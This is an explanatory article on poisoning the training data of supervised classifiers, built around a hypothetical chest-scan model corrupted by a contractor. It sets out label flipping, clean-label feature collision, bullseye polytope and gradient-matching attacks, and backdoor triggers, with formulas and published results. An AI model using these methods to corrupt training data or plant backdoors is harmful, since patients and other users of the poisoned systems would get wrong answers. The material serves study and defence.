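# Data poisoning of supervised learners and the legal status of the corrupted model

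## What does it mean to poison a supervised training set?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Supervised learning, the technique behind spam filters, malware detectors and much medical imaging software, is especially vulnerable because a supervised model learns what counts as a right answer entirely from examples that people have gathered. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) cites a study in which firms that work with machine learning feared poisoning more than any other attack on their models.

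### Learning from labelled examples

A hypothetical company wants to sell hospitals a program that sorts chest scans into "refer", meaning that a specialist should see the patient, and "do not refer". The company collects old scans, each with the answer a radiologist gave at the time, and the program learns from these rather than from rules someone has written. The radiologist's answer is the scan's label, and the scans with their labels make up the training set. Because the labels come from a short fixed list, the task is classification. If the company wanted a number instead, such as the width of a tumour in millimetres, the task would be regression, which is also supervised learning.

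The model itself is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Given a scan, it returns a probability for each answer. Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, and this measure is the loss. A common choice for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Averaged over the training set, it reads

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

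where $x_i$ is the i-th scan, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of scans and $\theta$ the parameters. The training program works out which small change to the parameters would lower $L$, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Suppose a half-trained model gives a probability of 90% to "refer" for a scan with an obvious tumour. If the label is "refer", the loss on that scan is about 0.11, so training has little to correct. If somebody has switched the label to "do not refer", the loss is about 2.30, roughly twenty times as much. Training will then adjust the parameters to reduce that loss even though the label is wrong, because the formula has no term for whether $y_i$ is true.

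A low loss on the training set proves little, since a model can memorise its examples. So the company holds some labelled scans back from training and uses them as a test set. The model's clean accuracy is the share of untampered scans it gets right. In the usual practice that Cinà and colleagues describe, the developer deploys the model if it scores well enough on the test set, assuming that it will do as well on new data.

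### Why the training set has to be honest

That last step assumes that the training scans, the test scans and the scans the hospital will take next year are all fair samples of the same population. Ordinary carelessness does limited damage because a tired radiologist mislabels scans in both directions, and over a large training set such errors tend to cancel. An attacker can do more damage by introducing errors that all push the model in the same direction.

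The test set doesn't offer much protection either. Developers commonly collect one dataset and then split it into training and test sets, so anyone who tampers with the data before the split may have corrupted both. Even a clean test set measures performance only on inputs like those it contains. If the model gives wrong outputs for one particular scan, or for scans with a particular mark, and the test set has none of these, the errors won't lower the score.

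A developer can guard against poisoning by collecting and labelling all its data in-house. Cinà and colleagues call that the ideal but add that many organisations cannot afford it. These organisations download data from the internet, buy labels from outside vendors, start from a model that somebody else has trained, or hand the training to a third party. The invented company outsources a smaller task. It hires a contractor to convert the scan files, crop the images and strip out the patients' names. The contractor can open and save every file, and alters some of the scans. The company trains its classifier on them, is pleased with the test score, and sells the product to a hospital. Neither the company nor the hospital knows what the contractor did.

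### Poisoning compared with fooling a finished model

Most of the field now shares a vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The current final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) gives a similar definition and contrasts poisoning with attacks on test data, the inputs a model receives after training.

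Those later attacks are called evasion. For example, someone puts a printed sticker on a stop sign, and a car's vision system misreads the sign. In the hospital, evasion would mean altering a patient's scan before it reaches the classifier. The model itself is unchanged, so it still classifies the next patient's scan properly. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so the fault is in every copy the company has sold. The contractor may have left the job months before the hospital starts using the model. The difference matters legally because the hospital still has the product it paid for after an evasion attack.

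Vassilev and colleagues put attacks that change a model's parameters directly in a separate category, model poisoning. The resulting model can be just as bad, but the attacker has not altered the training set, so checking it will not reveal the attack.

### What the attacker wants

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make the model worse in general. A contractor paid by a competitor might want the scan classifier to be so unreliable that hospitals send it back. The crude method is to flip labels. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier for pictures of dogs and parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on some training pictures, which tilts the boundary the model draws between the two groups, and some later pictures of both animals are misclassified. An attacker who only flips labels has to flip many of them, which makes the damage hard to miss. According to Vassilev and colleagues,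 routine monitoring of accuracy usually exposes this kind of attack.

Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen input, or a few. Here the contractor wants a particular person's scan to come back "do not refer" and does not mind if every other patient gets the right answer, so accuracy on clean data hardly changes. The attacker does not need to alter the scan when the hospital takes it, but must know in advance roughly what it will look like. An attack on a subpopulation falls between targeted poisoning and general sabotage. It makes the model fail for everyone who shares certain features, such as all patients over seventy. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

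A backdoor is a rule that the model learns alongside its proper task, which makes it give the attacker's answer whenever a certain trigger is present. The contractor might put a small bright square in the corner of some scans labelled "do not refer". If the model learns the connection, anyone who can put the same square on a later scan can make the classifier return "do not refer", whatever the scan shows. In the best-known demonstration, BadNets (2017), Gu and co-workers trained a traffic-sign classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign bore a yellow sticker. Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor works on inputs that the attacker had not seen at the time of the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

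Terminology varies between authors. NIST classifies indiscriminate attacks as "availability" attacks, because users lose a working service, and the other two as "integrity" attacks. Qiu uses "targeted" for any attack that makes the model give a particular wrong answer, even for thousands of inputs, so a result about "targeted" poisoning in one paper may not apply to another. The three aims are not quite exhaustive. Cinà and colleagues mention attacks that leave accuracy unchanged but make the model less fair, or make it slower and increase its electricity use.

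### What the attacker can do to the data

An attacker with access to a training set may be able to read it, add to it, alter examples, change labels or delete entries. An attacker may have some of these abilities without the others.

Reading the training data helps an attacker design poison, even though it changes nothing in the data. An attacker who has seen the training set, or can collect similar data, can train a private surrogate model, test poison on it, and then use whatever worked against the real model. Qiu compared eleven published attacks and found none designed solely for an attacker with no knowledge of the model or its data; most of those said to work without such knowledge relied on a surrogate. This finding may overstate the difficulty of crude attacks, since Vassilev and colleagues count simple label flipping as an attack that works without that knowledge.

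Adding examples is often the easiest power to get, since anyone can send email to a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. Control over labels is harder to get, and Qiu suggests that assuming attackers have it may be too generous. For example, an attacker can upload any file to the platforms where security firms collect malware, but antivirus software assigns the label. Similarly, if the radiologists' labels for the chest scans are in a separate file that the contractor cannot edit, the contractor can alter the images but must leave the labels correct. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and it is much harder to spot by eye.

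Deleting training data is also a form of poisoning, though it gets little attention and the NIST definition refers to inserting and modifying data but not to deleting it. If a contractor secretly removes most of the scans that show a rare disease, the company's model will be trained on very few examples of that disease, and there will be no altered file for an investigator to find.

### From spam filters to a standard vocabulary

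Spam filters were the first targets because they learned from messages that spammers wrote. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Vassilev and colleagues, however, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and co-workers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and co-workers attacked a spam filter with messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and began rejecting legitimate messages. Cinà and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which a firm floods people with spam that mentions a rival's name until their filters reject the rival's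 real promotions. In all three spam examples, the messages used to poison the filter were correctly labelled as spam.

These attackers chose their words by judgement. In 2012 Battista Biggio and co-workers instead calculated which added training example would most increase the error of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a boundary. BadNets followed five years later. Academic interest grew slowly and then quickly. Qiu counted one paper in 2016 with both "poisoning attack" and "supervised learning" in its title and abstract, and twelve in 2021. Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to count. Vassilev and colleagues think they are difficult to mount because the attacker needs access to the training process, but they list some, including campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

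The latest final edition of the NIST report is AI 100-2 E2025, from March 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft report under the same title on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents, systems that take actions as well as give answers, so the 2025 edition remains the natural reference for a plain classifier.

### What "legal status" can mean

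These terms don't settle any legal question. Vassilev and colleagues state that their document sets no legal standard and has no force of law. A court dealing with the scan classifier will use older legal categories, and several could apply at once.

A prosecutor considering criminal charges against the contractor would have to decide whether the model counts as a damaged computer system. The answer isn't obvious because the software runs without an error message and no file on the hospital's machines has changed since delivery. The contractor also had permission to open and save the scans.

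Regulatory law sets the conditions under which a company may sell or use a product, and empowers an authority to enforce them. A regulator would care less about the contractor's motives than about whether the classifier still meets the requirements for a medical product, and what the company must do once it learns that the classifier may not meet them.

Civil law lets one person or company claim a remedy, usually money, from another. If the classifier outputs "do not refer" for a patient with a tumour and the patient loses months of treatment, the patient will claim the product was defective. The company, the hospital and the contractor will then argue over who pays.

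A model's "legal status" can also mean whether its owner may keep it, regardless of how well it works. Suppose the contractor altered nothing, but the company had copied the scans from a hospital's archive without permission. Even if the classifier were excellent, the company would have built it from data it had no right to use, and the hospital or a regulator could ask whether the company may keep it.

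## How can a few altered examples change what a model learns?

The contractor in the chest-scan case can alter scans but not the company's training program. To steer the outcome, the contractor must predict how changes to the data will affect training. A classifier small enough to train by hand illustrates this.

### A boundary between six numbers

The classifier takes a single number and assigns it to the class with the nearer mean. The training examples are 1, 2 and 3 for class A, and 7, 8 and 9 for class B. The means are 2 and 8, so the boundary is 5.

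Suppose an attacker can add one example and chooses 14, labeled A. The mean of class A rises to 5 and the boundary moves to 6.5, so the model now classifies every input between 5 and 6.5 as A. It still classifies all six original examples correctly. But anyone who looks through the data will notice a 14 among the ones, twos and threes.

A more careful attacker adds no points and instead moves each A point up by 0.5, a change small enough that no training point looks wrong. This raises the mean of class A to 2.5 and moves the boundary to 5.25, a sixth as far as the earlier attack moved it. That is enough if the attacker only cares about an input of 5.2, which the model used to classify as B and now classifies as A.

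Statisticians often deal with outliers by using the median instead of the mean. With medians, the point at 14 moves the boundary only to 5.25, and a point at a million would move it no further. The half-unit shift moves the boundary to 5.25 whether we use means or medians, so the median gives no protection against it.

A poisoned example has less effect in a large training set. If class A had 999 examples with a mean of 2, adding the point at 14 would move the boundary by only 0.006. Attacks on real models can still succeed with few poisoned examples, because those models have thousands or millions of parameters and some of what they learn depends on very little data.

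### One optimisation problem inside another

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put the attacker's task into a general mathematical form. Most later papers use some version of this:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi}\; W(D', \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

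The right-hand part describes the company's training run. $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of clean examples, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned ones, and $\theta^\star$ is the set of parameters that minimise the training loss $L$ on the two together. The left-hand part describes the attacker's choice. $\Phi$ is the range of poison the attacker is able or willing to use, and $W$ measures the attacker's success on $D'$, a set of clean examples. An attacker who alters existing scans, as the contractor does, puts the altered versions in $D_p$ and removes the originals from $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

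The same formula covers several aims. For indiscriminate poisoning, $D'$ is a representative sample of scans and $W$ is the model's loss on it. For targeted poisoning, $D'$ may be one person's scan. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, $W$ is minus the model's loss with that answer treated as correct. This last version comes from *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017).

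Mei and Zhu also penalise the attacker for effort, and the best attack can depend heavily on how effort is measured. Their example uses the number of days that Lake Mendota, in the American Midwest, was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters almost every year slightly, and the paper's formula implies a change of about five days at each end of the century and less in between. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year by roughly 170 days. The same optimisation therefore produces both the careful attack and the outlier from the toy example.

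### Why nobody solves it exactly

In the toy example, adding one A point at $x$ moves the boundary to $4.75 + x/8$, so the best poison is the largest $x$ that $\Phi$ allows. A neural network has no such formula, and the attacker has to retrain the model to test each candidate set of poisoned examples.

Mei and Zhu point out that two-level problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Even when the training problem is convex (bowl-shaped), the combined problem usually is not. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, therefore settle for local optima, as nearly everyone does. Work on more rigorous solvers continues on a small scale. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, compares methods for shifting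 the answers in a regression dataset, using 100 training records.

In practice, the attacker starts with some poison, works out which small change to it would raise $W$, makes the change, and repeats. This is difficult because the poison affects $W$ only through the trained parameters $\theta^\star$, so the attacker needs to know how those parameters change when the poison does.

One method uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum. In the toy example this means that the distances of the A points from their mean $m$ add up to zero:

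$$(1-m)+(2-m)+(3-m)+(x-m)=0$$

If $x$ rises by 1, $m$ has to rise by a quarter to keep the balance. The attacker learns this without retraining anything. In general the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial\, \nabla_\theta L}{\partial x}$$

The last factor measures how moving the poisoned point changes its contribution to the loss gradient. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each parameter direction. The method works well for simple convex models. For larger models, Muñoz-González and colleagues explain, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of parameters and the time with the cube. A model with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries. The method also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum, which is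 rarely true of a neural network.

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid both requirements. They run a limited number of training steps and then work backwards through them, adding up how a change in the poison would have affected each step. Storing every intermediate set of parameters would take too much memory, so their program recovers each one by undoing the update that followed it. This back-gradient method made it feasible to poison a neural network directly, but it treats a shortened training run as if it were the full one.

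Later work has narrowed that gap. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) traces the development of these attacks from back-gradients to MetaPoison, which was designed to scale up and to transfer to models the attacker has not seen. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes the gradient through the whole of training, and its poison outperforms the best earlier attack by an order of magnitude. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) returns to the matrix $H$ with an approximation that takes less computation, and uses a second neural network to generate the poison from random noise.

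### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example affects one prediction. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for small linear models, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern ones. For a training example $z$ and a test input $z_{\text{test}}$, the influence is

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

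This is the rate at which the loss on the test input changes as $z$ gains weight in training. It comes from the same zero-gradient argument, and Koh and Liang note that for continuous data the resulting attack is equivalent to earlier ones. The theory requires a smooth, strictly convex loss and a fully trained model, but in a small network that met neither condition, the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86.

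The formula helps explain how a handful of examples can matter. An example with a high loss has a large gradient, so outliers and ambiguous cases have more influence. So does an example that moves the parameters in a direction where the rest of the data vary little, because few other examples counteract that change.

Koh and Liang altered training images for a classifier that told dogs from fish. It had 1,800 training images and correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For each of those 591, they looked for an invisible change to a single training image that would make the retrained model misclassify that test image, and they found one for 335 (57%). Changing two training images was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. Altering ambiguous images worked well. An invisible change to one photograph, which contained both a dog and a fish, changed the predictions for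 16 of 30 pictures of one author's dog.

These results are less alarming for the hospital than they look. Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of the network, designed a separate training set to attack each test image, and expected the attack to get harder with more training data. They also changed the training images so little that the altered pixel values round to the originals at 8 bits, so a contractor who saved an altered image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the poison.

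Defenders can also use the method. When Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset at random, checking the most influential emails uncovered the flips faster than checking the emails with the highest loss. According to *Small edits, large models* (2026), influence functions require too much computation to run on large language models. Researchers have turned to substitutes such as TrackStar, which compares the gradients of training documents with those of a query, and MAGIC, which works back through the entire training process.

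### Flipped labels

Flipping a label moves an example from one class to another, so it affects both. If the attacker in the toy example relabels 9 as A, the boundary moves from 5 to 5.625. Relabelling 7 instead moves it further, to 5.875, even though 7 is closer to the rest of class A. This happens because class B loses its lowest member, so its mean rises along with class A's.

The attacker has to choose which labels to flip, and there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 labels out of 1,000. Qiu describes a shortcut by Paudice and co-workers, who flip the label that does the most damage on a separate set of examples, then look for the next one.

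How far a flip moves the model depends partly on the loss function. With the logarithmic loss used for the scan classifier, an example's weight in training is one minus the probability the model gives to its label, so it can never exceed one. For the scan that the half-trained model put at 90% "refer", the weight is 0.1 with the correct label and 0.9 with the flipped one. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) contrasts hinge loss with squared error on this point. Hinge loss, the usual loss for a support vector machine, also caps the weight at one. With squared error, the weight is the size of the error and has no cap, so a very wrong label can move the model much further.

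A support vector machine also ignores examples that are well on the correct side of its boundary. Mei and Zhu observe that altering an example changes this kind of model only if the example has some loss. Flipping the label of an example that was well on the correct side gives it a loss, so it then affects the model.

The effect of a bad label also depends on how flexible the learner is. Suppose the toy classifier copied the label of the nearest training example instead of comparing means. Relabelling 8 as A would then change the answer for inputs between 7.5 and 8.5 and leave the boundary at 5. When the classifier compares means, the same flip moves the boundary to 5.75. A flexible learner may confine the damage to inputs near the bad label, but this doesn't help if the attacker is targeting one of those inputs.

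### The warfarin experiment

A regression model predicts a number, so an attacker can do more than swap one label for another. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. It includes a case study on warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too low and too high a dose. Legal papers have since quoted one of the study's figures, a 359% change in the doses of a tenth of patients, but that figure needs context.

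The original dataset recorded the demographic details, relevant genes, other medicines and warfarin dose of 5,700 patients. Jagielski and colleagues used 1,400 of these records, split equally into training, validation and test sets. The attacker added invented records and left the real ones unchanged. Each invented record began as a copy of a randomly chosen real one, with the dose reset to the opposite end of the permitted range. A program then adjusted both the dose and the patient's details, using gradients from the zero-gradient condition. The attacker knew the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

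The main results are for a poisoning rate of 20%, or one invented record for every four real ones. They cover two common forms of linear regression, ridge and LASSO, which differ in how they penalise large weights.

| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changed by at least | LASSO: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
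| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

The 359% in the last row is the LASSO figure for the smallest change in dose among the worst-affected tenth of patients, although the paper describes it as a maximum and elsewhere treats such figures as averages. The figure for ridge regression was higher, at 460%. A 139% increase would raise the median dose of 30 milligrams a week to about 72 milligrams. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients had their doses changed by 75%.

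A model predicted these doses for patients in a test set, and nobody took them. The 20% poisoning rate also favors the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely used higher rates, because attackers usually control only a small part of the data. The attack worked without full knowledge of the training set. When the attacker designed the poison on substitute data, the error on the warfarin task was 9% higher for LASSO and 30% higher for ridge than in the original attack.

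*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) revisited warfarin dosing with a simpler attack that flips the dose, at a poisoning rate of only 2%. The attack still reduced the number of patients who received an acceptable dose.

### What later work found about linear learners

The 2018 paper also proposed a defence, TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors and leaves out the rest. TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets in the study. But it needs the number of poisoned records as an input, and it relies on the harmful records being the ones that fit badly.

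Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested an attacker who maximises a weighted combination of damage and stealth, where stealth means keeping the poisoned points close to a clean model's predictions. When stealth had most of the weight, using TRIM or either of two other defences usually made the model less accurate than using no defence. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several genuine records and kept every poisoned one. Each stealthy point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model, but not the defence.

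*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why some datasets are much easier to poison than others. The researchers ran the best available attacks on linear classifiers with no defences, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate of a support vector machine rose by 2.4 percentage points when the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and by 31.9 points on the Enron spam dataset. The attacks all performed about equally well on any given dataset, which suggests that the data mattered more than the choice of attack.

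Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between the classes, the spread within each class, and the range of values the poison is allowed to take. The gap between the classes was about six times the spread in the digit data but barely larger than the spread in the Enron data. For a simplified one-dimensional case, they prove that the most effective poison sits at the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong label, much like the 14 in the toy example. High accuracy on clean data does not show that a classifier is safe from poisoning. After they removed the borderline emails from the Enron data, the classifier's error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33 percentage points.

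A model that resists poisoning for most people can still be vulnerable for some groups. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poison it took to make a linear classifier misjudge at least half of a chosen group, and found that the amount varied widely between groups. The best predictor they found was the difference in loss, on clean data, between the normal model and one that misjudges the group. If a scan classifier that misjudges patients over seventy fits the company's training set almost as well as one that doesn't, a small amount of poison can be enough to make training produce the worse model.

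## How can poison be hidden from people who inspect the data and test the model?

Before training its classifier, the company could ask a radiologist to check the label on each scan that the contractor returned. After training, an engineer will measure the model's accuracy on held-out scans. The contractor has to hide the poison from both of them. The radiologist will notice wrong labels and visible damage, so a clean-label attack leaves the labels correct and changes the pixels only slightly. The engineer will notice a general loss of accuracy, so the contractor tries to confine the model's errors to inputs that the test set doesn't contain.

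Wrong labels are surprisingly easy to find. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and ranked the whole set by the classifier's loss on each image. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. An inspector who finds a few such images will probably look for the rest.

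### Feature collision

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary through the space of those features. Developers with few images often take a network that someone else trained on a large collection, keep its feature layers fixed, and train only the last layer on their own data. This is the simplest form of transfer learning.

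The earliest clean-label attack designed for this situation comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose the contractor wants one patient's scan to come back "do not refer" although it shows a tumour. This scan is the target, $t$. The contractor picks a healthy scan $b$, the base, which the radiologist has correctly labelled "do not refer", and computes an altered version of it:

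$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features for the image $x$. The first term keeps the poison's features close to the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base's. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The program starts from the base image and repeatedly changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards the base's.

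Both terms can be small at once because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a single feature is a weighted sum of a million pixels, with a weight of 0.001 on half and −0.001 on the other half, and the base and target differ by 5,000 in this feature. With $\beta = 0.25$, the best poison brightens half the pixels and darkens the other half by four shades of grey, which moves the feature 4,000 closer to the target. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the feature by about 4. Real networks are not linear and have many features to match, but an attacker who knows the network can coordinate tiny changes in the same way.

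A radiologist who inspects the poison sees a healthy scan with the right label. The model's last layer, however, receives the features of a tumour with the label "do not refer". Training shifts the decision boundary until the poison is on the "do not refer" side, and the target scan usually ends up there too because its features are almost the same.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog-versus-fish task that Koh and Liang had used, with 1,800 clean training images. They added one poisoned image, retrained the last layer, and checked whether the network misclassified the target. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, whereas Koh and Liang had a 57% success rate when altering one training image. The retrained network misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%, and its accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points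 from 99.5%. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel could change by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100%. If a company trained on a hundred thousand scans, the last layer would be much less able to fit one odd example.

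The attack was also much weaker when the victim retrained every layer. In tests with a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, a single poison failed. Retraining changed the early layers so that the features of the poisoned frog moved back among those of the other frogs, and the target airplane stayed with the airplanes. The attacker had to use about 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it at 30% opacity. With 50 poisons, the network mistook the chosen bird for a dog in about 60% of trials. The attack worked better on unusual targets, with a success rate of 70% for the airplanes about which the network had been least confident, compared with 53% for airplanes picked at random. The overlay makes the poisons harder to hide, though, because some of the faint copies are visible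 on close inspection.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on knowing the victim's feature layers. If the contractor designed the poison on a surrogate, the company's network may give it different features, so that it no longer coincides with the target. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which makes several poisons whose features surround the target's. If a flat boundary leaves all the poisons on the same side, everything between them is on that side too, so the target only has to be somewhere between them.

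Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed a weakness in this approach. The earlier program had no reason to continue once the target was just inside the edge of the group, where a small difference between the surrogate and the victim's network could put it outside again. Their attack aims for the centre. For $k$ poisons and $m$ surrogates, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| f_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j)\right\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

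subject to a limit on how far any pixel may move. The sum inside the fraction is the average of the poisons' features, so the formula penalises any distance between that average and the target. Fixing the average in this way also removes the slowest part of the earlier computation, a search for the best weighting of the poisons.

In their main experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make a network classify one particular frog as a ship by altering five ship photographs among the 500 images used for fine-tuning. They designed the poison on 18 surrogate networks and tested it on eight victim networks, two of which had architectures not found among the surrogates. When the victims trained only the last layer, one version of the new attack had an average success rate about 7 percentage points higher than the convex polytope attack and took 88 minutes to compute instead of 1,002. When the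 victims retrained every layer, the improvement was about 27 points. In a shorter run over all 90 pairs of classes, with only the last layer trained, the attack succeeded in 41% of attempts.

So far the attacker has had the exact target image in advance. The contractor may have a patient's old scan, but not the one the hospital will take next year. Aghakhani and colleagues studied a similar problem with photographs of cars on a turntable. They aimed the poison at the average features of five photographs of the same car, then tested it on photographs from other angles. The attack worked on 49.6% of them, over 16 percentage points more than when they aimed at a single photograph, and still needed only five poisons.

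These results are for an attacker who has the data used to train the victim's feature layers. When the surrogates shared no training images with the victim, the success rate dropped to 20–25%, and aiming for the centre hardly helped.

### Matching gradients

Feature collision and bullseye polytope work best when the feature layers stay nearly fixed. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, set out to poison a network that the victim trains from scratch. The obvious method would be to put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label. At each step, the gradient from that example would push the parameters towards the wrong answer. A radiologist would spot the example, but the training program uses only the gradient, so the attacker can look for innocent-looking examples that produce a similar one:

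$$\nabla_\theta L(t,\, y_{\text{adv}}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The left side is the gradient that the target would produce with the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$. On the right, $x_i$ is one of $P$ training images that belong to that class, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\Delta_i$ is the perturbation.

The attacker starts with a network trained on clean data and holds its parameters fixed. A program computes both sides of the formula, measures the angle between them, and adjusts the perturbations to make the angle smaller. It trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit, and repeats these steps 250 times. Geiping and colleagues ran this from eight random starting points and kept the best result. They matched the direction of the gradients and ignored their length, which varies greatly during training.

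The poison needs to match only the direction of the attacker's gradient, not its size. Let $g$ be the gradient that the company's training program follows and $a$ the gradient of the attacker's loss. A step of size $\alpha$ changes the parameters by $-\alpha g$, so the attacker's loss changes by roughly $-\alpha\, g\cdot a$. If the angle between $g$ and $a$ is less than 90 degrees, $g\cdot a$ is positive and the attacker's loss falls. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for small steps, assuming the angle stays below 90 degrees from some point in training onwards. The attacker controls the angle at only one setting of the parameters, so the proof doesn't guarantee success. In the network they measured, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training with the poisoned data and turned negative without it.

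Gradient matching avoids the two-level optimisation problem that made earlier attacks on neural networks so slow. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, while gradient matching took less than four hours. With 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8 levels out of 255, it made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80% of the time.

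On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by up to 16 levels, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials. With their objectives put into the same program, feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of trials and bullseye polytope in 3.75%. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one run out of five and among the top five predictions in every run. That test allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which are harder to hide.

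Developers routinely shift, crop and mirror their training images at random, a practice called data augmentation that can make such poison much less effective. In one of the paper's experiments, augmentation cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kinds of random changes while designing the poison.

### The trigger as a shortcut

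A backdoor can change a model's answer on almost any scan without changing the accuracy the engineer measures. Suppose a simple linear classifier's score for "do not refer" is $w\cdot x + vz$, where $x$ is the scan, $w$ holds the ordinary weights, and $z$ is 1 if the scan has a bright square in the corner and 0 otherwise. The probability of "do not refer" is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. A scan with a tumour might score −4, which gives a probability of about 2%. If training has raised $v$ to 8, the same scan with the square scores +4, which gives about 98%. In a scan without the square, $z$ is 0 and $v$ has no effect on the answer, so testing on more clean scans would not show whether $v$ is 0 or 8.

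The same formula explains why attackers like to change labels. Only examples with the square can push $v$ up, and each one pushes in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives its label. If the contractor puts the square on the tumour scan and relabels it "do not refer", the push is 0.98. If the contractor puts it on a healthy scan that scores +4 and already has that label, the push is 0.02, about 55 times weaker, because the model already predicts that label without the square.

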